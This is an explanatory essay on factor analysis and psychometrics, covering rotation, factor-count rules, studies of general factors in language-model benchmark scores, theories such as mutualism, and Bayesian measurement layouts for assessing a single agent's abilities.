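Results were no better in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, where the three tasks for each function did not form a common factor in either species. The tasks in these studies are so noisy that they share too little variation for factor analysis to work, so the results do not show that executive functions are inseparable.

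### Choosing the number of factors

In an exploratory analysis, the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. Most rules for this start from *principal components*. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of their total variation as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The amount of variation a component captures is its *eigenvalue*. If every test has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests. For the three tests with correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the eigenvalues are 2.28, 0.45 and 0.27.

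The Kaiser rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, which account for more variation than a single test does. Here it keeps one. A *scree plot* shows the eigenvalues in order, and the analyst looks for the point where they level off. *Parallel analysis* compares them with the eigenvalues of random data for the same number of tests and test-takers, because chance correlations also produce components. With 27 unrelated tests and 29 test-takers, the largest component would capture about 13 percent of the variation, compared with 4 percent if the variation were split equally among the components. The Hull method looks for the point at which adding factors stops improving the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

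Components resemble factors, but they also include variation from each test's specific abilities and random error. The first component of the three tests captures 2.28/3 = 76 percent of the variation, while the single factor that generated the correlations explains only 65 percent. The share of variation attributed to "one dimension" can therefore be quite different under the two methods, even with the same data.

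### Rotation

The number of factors does not determine which factors they are. For any table of loadings Λ and any invertible matrix *T*,

$$\Lambda f = (\Lambda T)(T^{-1}f)$$

so the analyst can swap one set of factors for another and leave every prediction about the scores unchanged. This is called *rotation*. In the following example, there are two reading tests and two arithmetic tests. The correlation is 0.68 between tests of the same kind and 0.32 between tests of different kinds.

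| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of each reading test | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.71 and 0.42 | 0.82 and 0 |
| Loadings of each arithmetic test | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.71 and −0.42 | 0 and 0.82 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Natural names for the factors | Reading; arithmetic | General ability; reading rather than arithmetic | Reading; arithmetic |

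All three solutions reproduce the correlations equally well. In solution A, each factor explains 34 percent of the variation, so a researcher who published it would report two separate abilities of equal importance. In B, the first factor explains 50 percent and the second 18, so the researcher would report a dominant general ability.

Analysts usually choose a rotation in which each test loads strongly on few factors, because such factors are easier to name. Varimax rotation does this while keeping the factors uncorrelated, as in A, and oblimin rotation does it while allowing them to correlate, as in C. The preference for simple patterns is reasonable, but it is an assumption the analyst adds to the data. Confirmatory analysis usually leaves no freedom to rotate, because the analyst has fixed some loadings at zero. If those zeros are wrong, the named abilities may be wrong too.

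### Studies of language models

Two studies applied factor analysis to language models in 2023. Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* found one factor, while *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, by Burnell, Hao and colleagues, found three. Two more studies followed in 2024, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones in these four studies, which are now mainly of historical interest. Burnham returned to the question in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Krakauer did so in 2026, as did Haznitrama and colleagues, as background to their tests of spatial memory and reasoning.

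| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors or components (share of variation explained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | Exploratory factor analysis | One factor, 85% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Exploratory factor analysis, rotated | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor, 66%, plus a weaker one |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | First nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
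| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal components | First about half, second much smaller |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First 90% |

Some of the disagreement comes from rotation. The 33 percent for the largest factor in Burnell and colleagues is a figure after rotation, like the 34 percent in solution A. In their data, the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. If the average correlation among *K* tests is *r*, the first unrotated component must capture at least

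$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

of the variation, which is 58 percent for 27 tasks. Burnell and colleagues could therefore have reported a dominant general component as well. They found three abilities because the Hull method recommended three factors and they rotated those factors into a simple pattern, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning.

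The choice of tests also matters. Ilić started with 60 subtests, dropped any on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26 percent (guessing gives about 25), and kept 22. Of these, 19 came from MMLU, a single benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Their average correlation with one another and with the other three tests was 0.84. TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions, fitted least well. It had a loading of 0.57, while most of the others were above 0.9. Parallel analysis suggested a second factor, but the other three rules Ilić applied did not. Ilić rejected the second factor because it had a correlation of 0.8 with the first and was the main factor only for TruthfulQA. That was reasonable for those 22 tests, but the result is weak evidence of how many abilities a broader set would reveal.

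Ilić and Gignac used a somewhat more varied set that included several kinds of mathematics, and the average correlation fell to 0.73. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for rating the demands of tasks, cites the conflict between findings of one factor and three as an example of what happens when tests are not diverse enough. More recent benchmark collections look broader, but they still leave little variation for additional factors to explain. Haznitrama and colleagues again found a single general factor across their ten benchmarks. The median correlation between benchmarks from different categories is 0.68, not far below the 0.79 that Epoch AI reports within categories.

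### The effect of which models are compared

Loadings and factors are *population-dependent*, meaning they change when test-takers enter or leave the data. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks with results covering many years tend to correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose that among models of the same age, two benchmarks each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.3. If progress over several years adds 3 units of fully shared variance to each benchmark, the correlation across all the models is (0.3 + 3)/(1 + 3), or about 0.83. The general factor now looks much stronger, even though the models of any one year are as specialised as before.

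Krakauer compared models from three periods on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component captured 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent in the following months, and 64 percent among models released after step-by-step reasoning arrived in September 2024. Krakauer reads the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but acknowledges that the samples are too small to confirm it. The last group had only four models, and with so few, the first component would capture about 60 percent of the variation on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. The 64 percent is therefore little evidence of specialisation. Specialisation may well have increased, but testing that would take many more models from the same period, all scored on the same benchmarks.

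A few unusual models can also create a factor. In Burnell and colleagues' results, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, while the next best model scored 1.0 and most scored below zero. Those two models account for about four fifths of all the variation in the factor. Any tasks at which they excelled would have been grouped into the same factor, whether or not the tasks needed the same ability. This might explain why a test of social bias and a test for toxic comments loaded heavily on "reasoning". A second, Bayesian analysis produced nearly the same three factors, but it used the same 29 models, so it would not have corrected for the influence of those two. The factor model also fit the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, and a good fit usually requires about 0.95.

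Burnham had a similar problem naming the second component in the Epoch data. Models that scored high on it did well at operating computers and office tasks, and relatively badly at video and difficult mathematics, so Burnham first described it as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. Then a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component could reflect a real trade-off between skills or one company's priorities, and we cannot tell which from the correlations. According to parallel analysis, it was also only slightly larger than a component produced by noise would be. Epoch filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

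### When a planned model fails

To avoid naming factors after the fact, Ilić and Gignac borrowed their model's structure from research on human intelligence, with a general factor above four broad abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular fields. The best-fitting version of this model contained negative variances, which are impossible, so they had to abandon it.

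Ilić and Gignac replaced it with a bifactor model. All 12 tests load on a general factor, and the tests of knowledge and reading also load on a second one. Three extra links allow for pairs of very similar tests, such as European and American history. The model fits well, with a comparative fit index of 0.98. But they developed it using the same results they then fitted it to, so its good fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a model specified in advance. Fitting it to a new set of language models would be a fairer test.

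*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports comparable difficulties with the Open LLM Leaderboard, the public ranking that Ilić had used. For the leaderboard's first version, attempts to improve the fit often produced statistical models for which the computer could find no stable solution. The second version, which used different benchmarks, gave an interpretable structure.

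### Predicting new tasks without naming the abilities

Ruan and colleagues had a more practical aim. They wanted to predict how well large models would do on a task when only small models had tried it. They reduced eight benchmark scores to three components for each model and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \text{logistic}(\beta_1S_1+\beta_2S_2+\beta_3S_3+\alpha)$$

where *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the model's levels on the components, and α and the β weights belong to the new task. By default, they estimated the weights from 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and tested the predictions on 30 larger ones.

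This worked for several abilities, such as unscrambling words, that other researchers had called "emergent" because they seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The components predicted the larger models' scores much more accurately than the computing power used in training did. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in advance, and the predictions held up for models released later, including one with 405 billion parameters. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on two tests of models acting as agents from the performance of weaker models, though each of these checks covered only one or two held-out models.

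The study calls the components general, reasoning and programming capability, but rotating the components would leave every prediction the same, because the β weights would change to compensate. Accurate forecasts therefore support the claim that a few numbers describe most of the differences among these models on these tasks, but they do not establish which abilities those numbers represent.

Components also absorb the random error and peculiarities of the benchmarks that produced them, which can make their predictions worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) combined the two approaches in a model that separates measurement error from ability, as factor analysis does, and includes the size of each language model. Kearns thinks the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. Kearns's model predicted scores on benchmarks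 outside the original set more accurately than the components did.

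## What a common factor means

If the dominant factor among language models mostly reflects their size, as Kearns thinks, then a factor can fit benchmark scores well without being an ability. Psychologists have had a similar argument about people ever since Spearman proposed *g*. Several different mechanisms would make scores on mental tests correlate, and the factor is a capability that a person has under only some of them.

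### One cause or many

On the *realist* reading, the factor exists in each person and causes the scores. *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022) describes general intelligence in Spearman's theory as a stable trait that causes test results but cannot be observed directly. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. Later candidates for the factor include processing speed, working memory and brain size. According to *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006), ample evidence shows that such things matter for intelligence, but researchers have not generally accepted any of them as the single cause.

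The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative with no general ability at all. He suggested that the mind has a large number of small, independent processes and that each test uses a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 processes, all equally variable, and a test score is the sum of the processes the test uses. Two tests that each use a random half will have about 250 processes in common out of 500, so their correlation is about 250/500 = 0.5. If test *i* uses a share *p*ᵢ of the *N* processes, then on average

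$$r_{ij} = \frac{N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N p_i}\,\sqrt{N p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}$$

This is the formula for a single factor, with √*p* as the loading. A test that uses 81 percent of the processes has a loading of 0.9, and one that uses 36 percent has a loading of 0.6. The factor here corresponds to the sum of all 1,000 processes. But two people can have the same sum and be strong in completely different processes, so it would be a mistake to look for one thing they share.

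Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections to Thomson's theory, which they take from Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use few processes. Second, some tests that look unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, although losing some of the shared processes should affect nearly everything. The first two objections are not decisive, since a test with narrow content might still use many processes, and we can't tell from the surface which processes two tests share. The third is more serious for a version of the theory in which every test draws at random from the whole brain, but less of a problem if related tests draw mostly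 on the same region.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, *mutualism*. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. If most abilities help one another in this way, they will end up correlated even if they started out unrelated. The equation comes from biologists' models of species that share an ecosystem:

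$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ is its growth rate, *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$$

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities. They drew every person's limits independently, with an average of 3, and set every *M* to 0.05. With these values, the final level of each ability works out at

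$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\,(K_1 + \dots + K_{16})}{1.05}$$

so the average level is 12 instead of 3, and each ability depends partly on all 16 limits. The correlation between any two abilities should be 0.51. The simulated correlations were indeed close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. One simulated person may do well because of high limits for memory and another because of high limits for language, yet both get a high score on the factor.

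The result still held when the influences varied in strength and about 5 percent of them were harmful. When abilities in the same group helped one another more (0.08) than abilities in different groups (0.02), the simulation produced four correlated group factors with a general factor above them, a pattern much like the one found in real intelligence test scores.

### Overlapping bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway's *process overlap theory* (2016) combines Thomson's idea with the conjunctive rule. A test uses some processes specific to its subject, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive processes. The executive processes act as bottlenecks. They are also involved in far more tests, so they produce most of the correlation between different subjects.

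In a simplified, invented example, each of three tests needs two executive processes, and a person's chance of success is the product of their chances of handling each process. The first test needs shifting and updating, the second updating and inhibition, and the third shifting and inhibition. People handle each process on either 50 or 90 percent of items, with equal probability and independently of the other processes. Every pair of tests then has a correlation of 0.48. A single factor with loadings of 0.69 reproduces these correlations exactly, although no process is needed for all three tests.

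### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Van der Maas and colleagues point out that their simplest version of mutualism is statistically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings, so no amount of correlational data could distinguish the two. Other versions make different predictions, such as one in which the abilities are arranged in a circle and each helps only its neighbours.

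When all the correlations in a dataset are positive, the first principal component gives every test a positive weight, whatever mechanism produced the correlations. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes van Bork and colleagues as saying that any such data will support a general factor. That is too strong if it means the strict one-factor model, which can fail with four or more tests. When that model fails, though, analysts usually add narrower factors and keep the general one.

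Bifactor models fit better than *higher-order* models in more than 90 percent of published comparisons on intelligence tests. In a higher-order model, the general factor affects tests only through narrower abilities, not directly as in a bifactor model. To test how much the better fit proves, Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, simulated 3,000 sets of scores on 15 subtests. A third came from a bifactor model, a third from a higher-order model, and a third from a network in which the subtests were directly related and there was no general factor. When the correct model was among the candidates, the fit statistics identified it about 95 percent of the time. But when only the bifactor and higher-order models were compared on the network data, the bifactor model fit better every time. A bifactor model can therefore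 win a comparison even when there is no general factor, because it is flexible enough to summarise a structure that neither model describes.

Changing one ability and measuring the others is more informative. In the mutualism simulation, raising one of a person's limits by 1 would eventually raise that ability by 1.14 and each of the other 15 by 0.19. If a common cause fully explained the correlations, improving one specific skill would not improve the others. Under Thomson's theory, improving a process would help only on the tests that use it. Process overlap theory also predicts the largest benefit for people for whom that process was the bottleneck.

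Kan and colleagues cite studies of development in which growth in one mathematical skill improved another, and vocabulary and reasoning with visual patterns each benefited from growth in the other. This favours mutualism over a pure common cause, but abilities could both help one another and depend on something like processing speed. Mutualism also fits the old finding that test results in the first three years of life barely correlate with results at 18, because early differences do not last in the simulations. But infant and adult tests involve very different tasks, which could explain the finding just as well.

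### Differences between people and processes inside one

Even if a common cause exists, it may not explain how any one person produces their answers. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that using a factor model to measure something commits the user to the realist reading, but that the model concerns differences between people. It can support the claim that Ana scores higher than Ben because she has more of the ability. Showing that the ability is a process in Ana's head that produced her answers would need separate evidence about what happens inside one person.

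Two abilities can even be related in opposite ways across people and within one person. Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so across people speed and accuracy go together, and a factor analysis would find one "typing skill". But a typist who tries to type faster than usual makes more mistakes. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, trace the gap between these two levels to a division in psychology that Lee Cronbach described in 1957, between research on how cognition works in general and research on how individuals differ.

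A related consequence matters a great deal for anyone trying to list a system's capabilities. If two tests share only one ability, and that ability adds to the score on each, their covariance is

$$\text{cov}(x_1, x_2) = w_1 w_2\,\text{var}(\theta)$$

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are how strongly the scores depend on the ability θ. If everyone has the same level, var(θ) is zero, and the ability contributes nothing to the correlation however large the weights are.

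The same happens when a task needs several abilities at once. Suppose one test needs object permanence and navigation, and another needs object permanence and memory. An agent without object permanence always fails both. An agent with it passes each test at a rate set by the other ability, either 50 or 90 percent with equal probability. The three abilities are unrelated to one another. The table shows the correlation between the two scores in different populations of agents.

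| Agents with object permanence | Correlation between the two tests |
|---|---|
| None | Undefined (every score is zero) |
| 10% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.55 |
| 99% | 0.11 |
| All | 0 |

In every row, object permanence raises average success from zero to 70 percent, but the factor shrinks from dominant to nonexistent as the ability becomes more common. If all the agents lack it, the analyst has nothing to correlate and would probably drop both tests as too hard.

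So a factor analysis of current language models is unlikely to find a factor for basic English grammar, even though nearly every benchmark in English depends on it. The same analysis of models from ten years ago might well have found one. A capability can therefore be present and important without appearing as a factor, and the factors can change over time without any model having changed internally.

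### Does the dominant factor stand in for size?

Kearns's argument is about the size of language models. People have no equivalent of a parameter count that largely predicts their test scores. The models in Kearns's data range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. An analyst who looks only at the scores is therefore likely to find a factor that rises with size, and may call it general ability.

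Kearns examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that earlier language models found difficult. In a standard analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the five explained together. It had the highest loading of the five on 15 of the tasks. The logarithm of model size accounted for about half of the variation in this factor (*R*² = 0.47).

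Kearns's *structured capabilities model* puts size into the equations:

$$\text{capabilities} = w\,\log(\text{size}) + \text{remainder}, \qquad \text{scores} = \Lambda \times \text{capabilities} + \text{error}$$

Before fitting the model, Kearns corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds, so that capability and raw score have the S-shaped relationship of item response theory. The analysis differs from the standard one in two ways: the S-shaped curve and the size term. Kearns also fitted versions with only one of these changes, which shows the effect of each.

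| Model fitted to log-odds scores | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA, a measure of misfit (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC, which penalises extra parameters (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| Share of the three largest factors | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Including size made the correlations fit slightly worse but improved the AIC considerably. Kearns takes the better AIC as support for the structured model. It shows that a model's size helps to predict its scores, which few people would doubt, but it's weaker evidence about what the factors are.

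The last row of the table is more damaging to the argument. The S-shaped curve had already broken up the dominant factor in the version without size, although Kearns says that including size shows the factor to be illusory. The factors that replaced it are still related to size, with *R*² values of 0.38, 0.55 and 0.42 for the three largest. They also appear at different sizes. The first covers tasks such as counting objects, the second includes detecting sarcasm, and the third, found mostly in the largest models, includes tracking objects as people swap them. Kearns interprets them as distinct capabilities, but they might also be groups of easy, medium and hard tasks.

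A simpler calculation in the thesis better shows how much size explains. Kearns predicted each task's scores from size alone, subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue, out of a possible 19, fell from 11.7 to 9.3. Size is part of the general factor, but most of the correlation remains after its effect is removed.

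Kearns also compared the model's predictions with those of Ruan and colleagues' principal components. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the remaining task to learn how the capabilities relate to it, and predicted the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its difference from the components was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). One task, about working out when someone was free to go somewhere, accounts for about 70 percent of the gap. The structured model also used information about size that the component method did not. So the claim that its capabilities generalise better is still unproven.

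### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the same public leaderboard but analysed individual answers from 4,287 submitted models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures. Fitting all roughly 20,700 items at once was impractical, so they repeatedly drew small random samples of items and combined the results.

| Structure | Misfit to correlations (RMSEA) | Telling right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | Average prediction error |
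|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| General ability acting through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor: general ability plus six unrelated ones | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Bifactor with correlated narrower abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

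The last two columns are for answers held out of the fitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model, which predicted these answers best and had the second-best fit to the correlations. However, it predicted only slightly better than a model with six unrelated abilities, which explains very poorly why benchmarks correlate. The evidence for a general factor therefore comes almost entirely from the correlations between benchmarks.

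The bifactor result calls for caution because Kan and colleagues' simulations suggest that a bifactor model can fit best even when no general factor exists. Hardy and colleagues note that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors in human data, and that nobody has established whether they do the same for language models. When they randomly reassigned items to benchmarks and refitted the models, the bifactor model's misfit rose only from 0.049 to 0.058, so much of its good fit comes from flexibility rather than from the benchmarks measuring separate things.

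Two kinds of dependence complicate the analysis. The first is between items. Even under the best structure, some pairs of items remained more closely related than the factors could explain, perhaps because they share a format that certain models handle badly. The second is between submissions. Many entries on the leaderboard are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so they are not independent test-takers. In an invented case, 4,000 submissions come from 40 base models, 100 from each, and the correlation between versions of the same base is 0.8. For estimating an average, they are worth only

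$$\frac{4000}{1 + 99 \times 0.8} \approx 50$$

independent models. If one popular base happens to be good at both mathematics and following instructions, its hundred descendants will also make those two abilities look related.

Hardy and colleagues estimated the sources of variation in the submissions' benchmark scores. The difficulty of the benchmark accounted for 43 percent, the contributor for about 9 percent, the model's architecture for 4 percent and the type of tuning for 2 percent. "Contributor" means the account that uploaded the model, together with whether the model and its base are still available. Its share probably reflects differences in training data and methods that the leaderboard doesn't record. About 40 percent of the variation was linked to model size, but the average effect of size accounted for only 13.5 percent. The rest of that 40 percent came from size mattering more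 in some settings than in others.

To describe how consistent the effect of size is, Hardy and colleagues calculated

$$R = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \tau^2}$$

where β is the average gain from a tenfold increase in size and τ² is the variance of that gain. For observed scores, *R* was 0.53. The standard deviation of the gain was 94 percent of the average, so in a setting one standard deviation below average, a larger model would be hardly any better. For the general factor, *R* was 0.97.

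This striking contrast comes partly from how the two figures are defined. For observed scores, τ² includes differences between benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of tuning, whereas for the general factor it reflects how much the gain varies across repeated samples of items, after controls for contributor and tuning. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly interchangeable. The general factor is also defined as what the benchmarks have in common, so any difference in how much they benefit from size goes into the narrower factors. Among those, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose substantially with size (0.52 per tenfold increase, against 1.05 for the general factor). The figure of 0.97 is good evidence that the association between size and the general factor is stable in these data, but it provides no evidence about whether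 the factor is a single capability.

The choice of score matters most for the top-ranked models. Ranking models by the general factor gave a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's own ranking, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the highest places are sensitive to noise. That is plausible, but their estimates of the general factor also use each model's size, tuning and contributor, so the new ranking is not just a less noisy ranking based on the same answers.

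### What adjusting for size can settle

The comparison with children's ages is helpful here. Suppose that among children from five to twelve, vocabulary and arithmetic each have a correlation of 0.8 with age and 0.7 with each other. Among children of the same age, the correlation would be

$$\frac{0.7 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 0.17$$

Most of the original correlation came from comparing older children with younger ones. A researcher who wants to know whether children with large vocabularies are also good at arithmetic for their age should adjust for age. But the adjustment does not show that the twelve-year-olds lack arithmetic ability or that their advantage in it isn't real.

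Size works in a similar way. Making a model larger may be one way to give it capabilities, though size isn't itself a capability. After adjusting for size, Kearns still finds a correlation of 0.48, which suggests that models that are unusually good at one task for their size are also unusually good at others. This correlation doesn't explain why large models do better at nearly everything. They could have one general ability that grows with size, or a hundred separate abilities that all grow with size, and the adjustment would remove either.

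The remaining correlation doesn't have to come from a common ability either. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in the amount and quality of their training data and in how their developers tuned them afterwards, and any of these could raise many scores at once. An analyst could try to adjust for these differences too, but adjusting for everything that makes one model better than another would leave no differences to analyse.

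Experiments could tell us more than adjustments. Researchers can train models of several sizes on identical data to separate size from the other things that usually come with it. They can also train copies of one model, each on a different skill, and see which other scores improve. If training in arithmetic also improved logic and planning, that would suggest shared processes or skills that support one another. If only arithmetic improved, the correlation across the leaderboard would more likely come from developers improving many separate skills at once.

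## Inferring one system's abilities from known task demands

Estimating correlations or the item difficulties of item response theory requires many test-takers, but someone who has built one robot or studies one chimpanzee wants to know what that individual can do. The tester can instead describe what each task demands. If one reward is twice as far away as another, or stays hidden for three seconds longer, the tester knows which task demands more navigation or memory without seeing anyone attempt it. The tester can then compare the individual's successes and failures with those demands.

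Gerhard Fischer, a psychologist in Vienna, took an early step in this direction in 1973 with the *linear logistic test model*. It keeps Rasch's formula for a single ability but builds the difficulty of each item from the item's features:

$$b_i = c + \sum_k \eta_k q_{ik}$$

Here *q*ᵢₖ is the amount of feature *k* in item *i*, ηₖ is how much each unit of that feature adds to the difficulty, and *c* is a constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is −2, each hiding place adds 0.6 and each second out of sight adds 0.3. An item with three hiding places and a two-second wait has a difficulty of 0.4. One with six hiding places and a four-second wait has a difficulty of 2.8. The tester can calculate both difficulties before anyone tries the items. An agent with an ability of 1 should pass the first item 65 percent of the time and the second 14 percent.

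Fischer's model still needs data from many agents to estimate the weights. It also represents only one ability, so an extra hiding place makes an item harder by the same amount for everyone, including agents with an excellent memory.

### Reasoning back from one child's answers

Mislevy's two-way reasoning between skills and answers relies on *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which arrows run from unobserved qualities of a pupil to the answers they affect. Once the tester has stated how likely each answer is for each kind of pupil, Bayes' theorem gives the reverse:

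$$P(\text{pupil} \mid \text{answers}) = \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{pupil})\,P(\text{pupil})}{P(\text{answers})}$$

One of Mislevy's examples uses Robert Siegler's balance-beam problems. A child sees weights at various distances on either side of a pivot and predicts which side will go down. Siegler proposed that children pass through stages. At stage 0 they ignore both weight and distance. At stage I they look only at weight, and at stage II they consider distance when the weights are equal. At stage III they know that both always matter but don't know how to combine them, and at stage IV they multiply weight by distance.

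Two kinds of problem separate most of these stages. In the first, the weights are equal and the distances differ. In the second, one side has more weight and the other more distance, and the heavier side goes down. A child at stage I gets the second kind right for the wrong reason, while a child at stage III, who understands more, often gets it wrong. The table gives Mislevy's estimates of the chance of a correct answer and the share of children at each stage. The last two columns show the probability of each stage, calculated with Bayes' theorem, for two children who each got one problem right.

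| Stage | Right on equal weights | Right on conflict | Share of children | First right, second wrong | First wrong, second right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 26% | 22% | 19% |
| I | 3% | 97% | 23% | under 1% | 73% |
| II | 88% | 88% | 16% | 7% | 6% |
| III | 98% | 33% | 28% | 70% | 1% |
| IV | 94% | 94% | 8% | 2% | 1% |

Both children scored one out of two, but the first is probably at stage III and the second at stage I. Mislevy describes such evidence using a distinction from the jurist John Henry Wigmore. Ten correct answers to one kind of problem *corroborate* each other, while a success on one kind and a failure on another *converge* on an explanation that neither would support alone.

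The network can assess a child from that child's answers alone, but a sample of children was needed once to calibrate the problems by estimating the chances in the table.

### Measurement layouts

Voudouris (2026), who treats capabilities as dispositions, argues that benchmark averages and item response theory both fail to measure them. Burden and colleagues proposed an alternative called a *measurement layout*, a Bayesian network that connects the features of each task to the abilities of a single agent, without using results from other agents.

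The modeller first lists the task features that might affect the result, such as the distance to a reward, and then the properties of the agent that might matter: its abilities, its biases and a level of noise for everything unexplained. The modeller then writes *linking functions*, which are equations that give the agent's chance of coping with each demand. These equations also combine the chances, by a conjunctive or compensatory rule, into a chance of success on the whole task. Most of the links are S-shaped functions of ability minus demand.

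Each ability has the same unit as the demand it has to meet. If distance is in metres, a navigation ability of 20 means the agent succeeds half the time at a distance of 20 metres. The estimate doesn't depend on other agents' results, so it stays the same when a new agent is added to the data, unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can change.

Before looking at any results, the modeller also states how plausible each possible profile is. The results then update these *prior* probabilities:

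$$P(\text{profile} \mid \text{results}) \propto P(\text{profile}) \prod_i P(\text{result}_i \mid \text{profile}, \text{demands}_i)$$

Nobody can calculate this exactly for several abilities, so a program draws a large sample of profiles in which more probable ones appear more often. Burden and colleagues drew two chains of 1,000 profiles for each agent. The sample's average is the estimate, and its spread measures the uncertainty. To predict the result of a new task, the modeller puts the task's demands and the sampled profiles into the same equations.

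### The Animal-AI equations, and a prediction

The first test used agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest held in 2019. Its tasks took their inspiration from experiments on animals, as *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* explains. Burden and colleagues picked 69 tasks in which an agent only has to find a reward and go to it, and they analysed 68 entries whose design they did not know. The layout has two abilities, navigation (*N*) and vision (*V*), along with a left-right bias (β) and a noise level (*n*). The published equations are

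$$\text{navigation} = \text{logistic}\!\left(N - d\left(1+\tfrac{h}{2}\right) + \beta x\right)$$

$$\text{vision} = \text{logistic}(V - s)$$

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-n)\times\text{navigation}\times\text{vision} + n\nu$$

The distance to the reward, *d*, runs from 0 to 5.3. The variable *h* is 0 if the reward starts in front of the agent, 0.5 if it is to one side and 1 if it is behind, so a reward behind the agent counts as one and a half times as far away. The variable *x* is −1 for a reward on the left, 0 for one in the middle and 1 for one on the right. The visual demand, *s*, runs from 0 for the largest rewards to 1.9 for the smallest, and ν is one minus the agent's average success rate.

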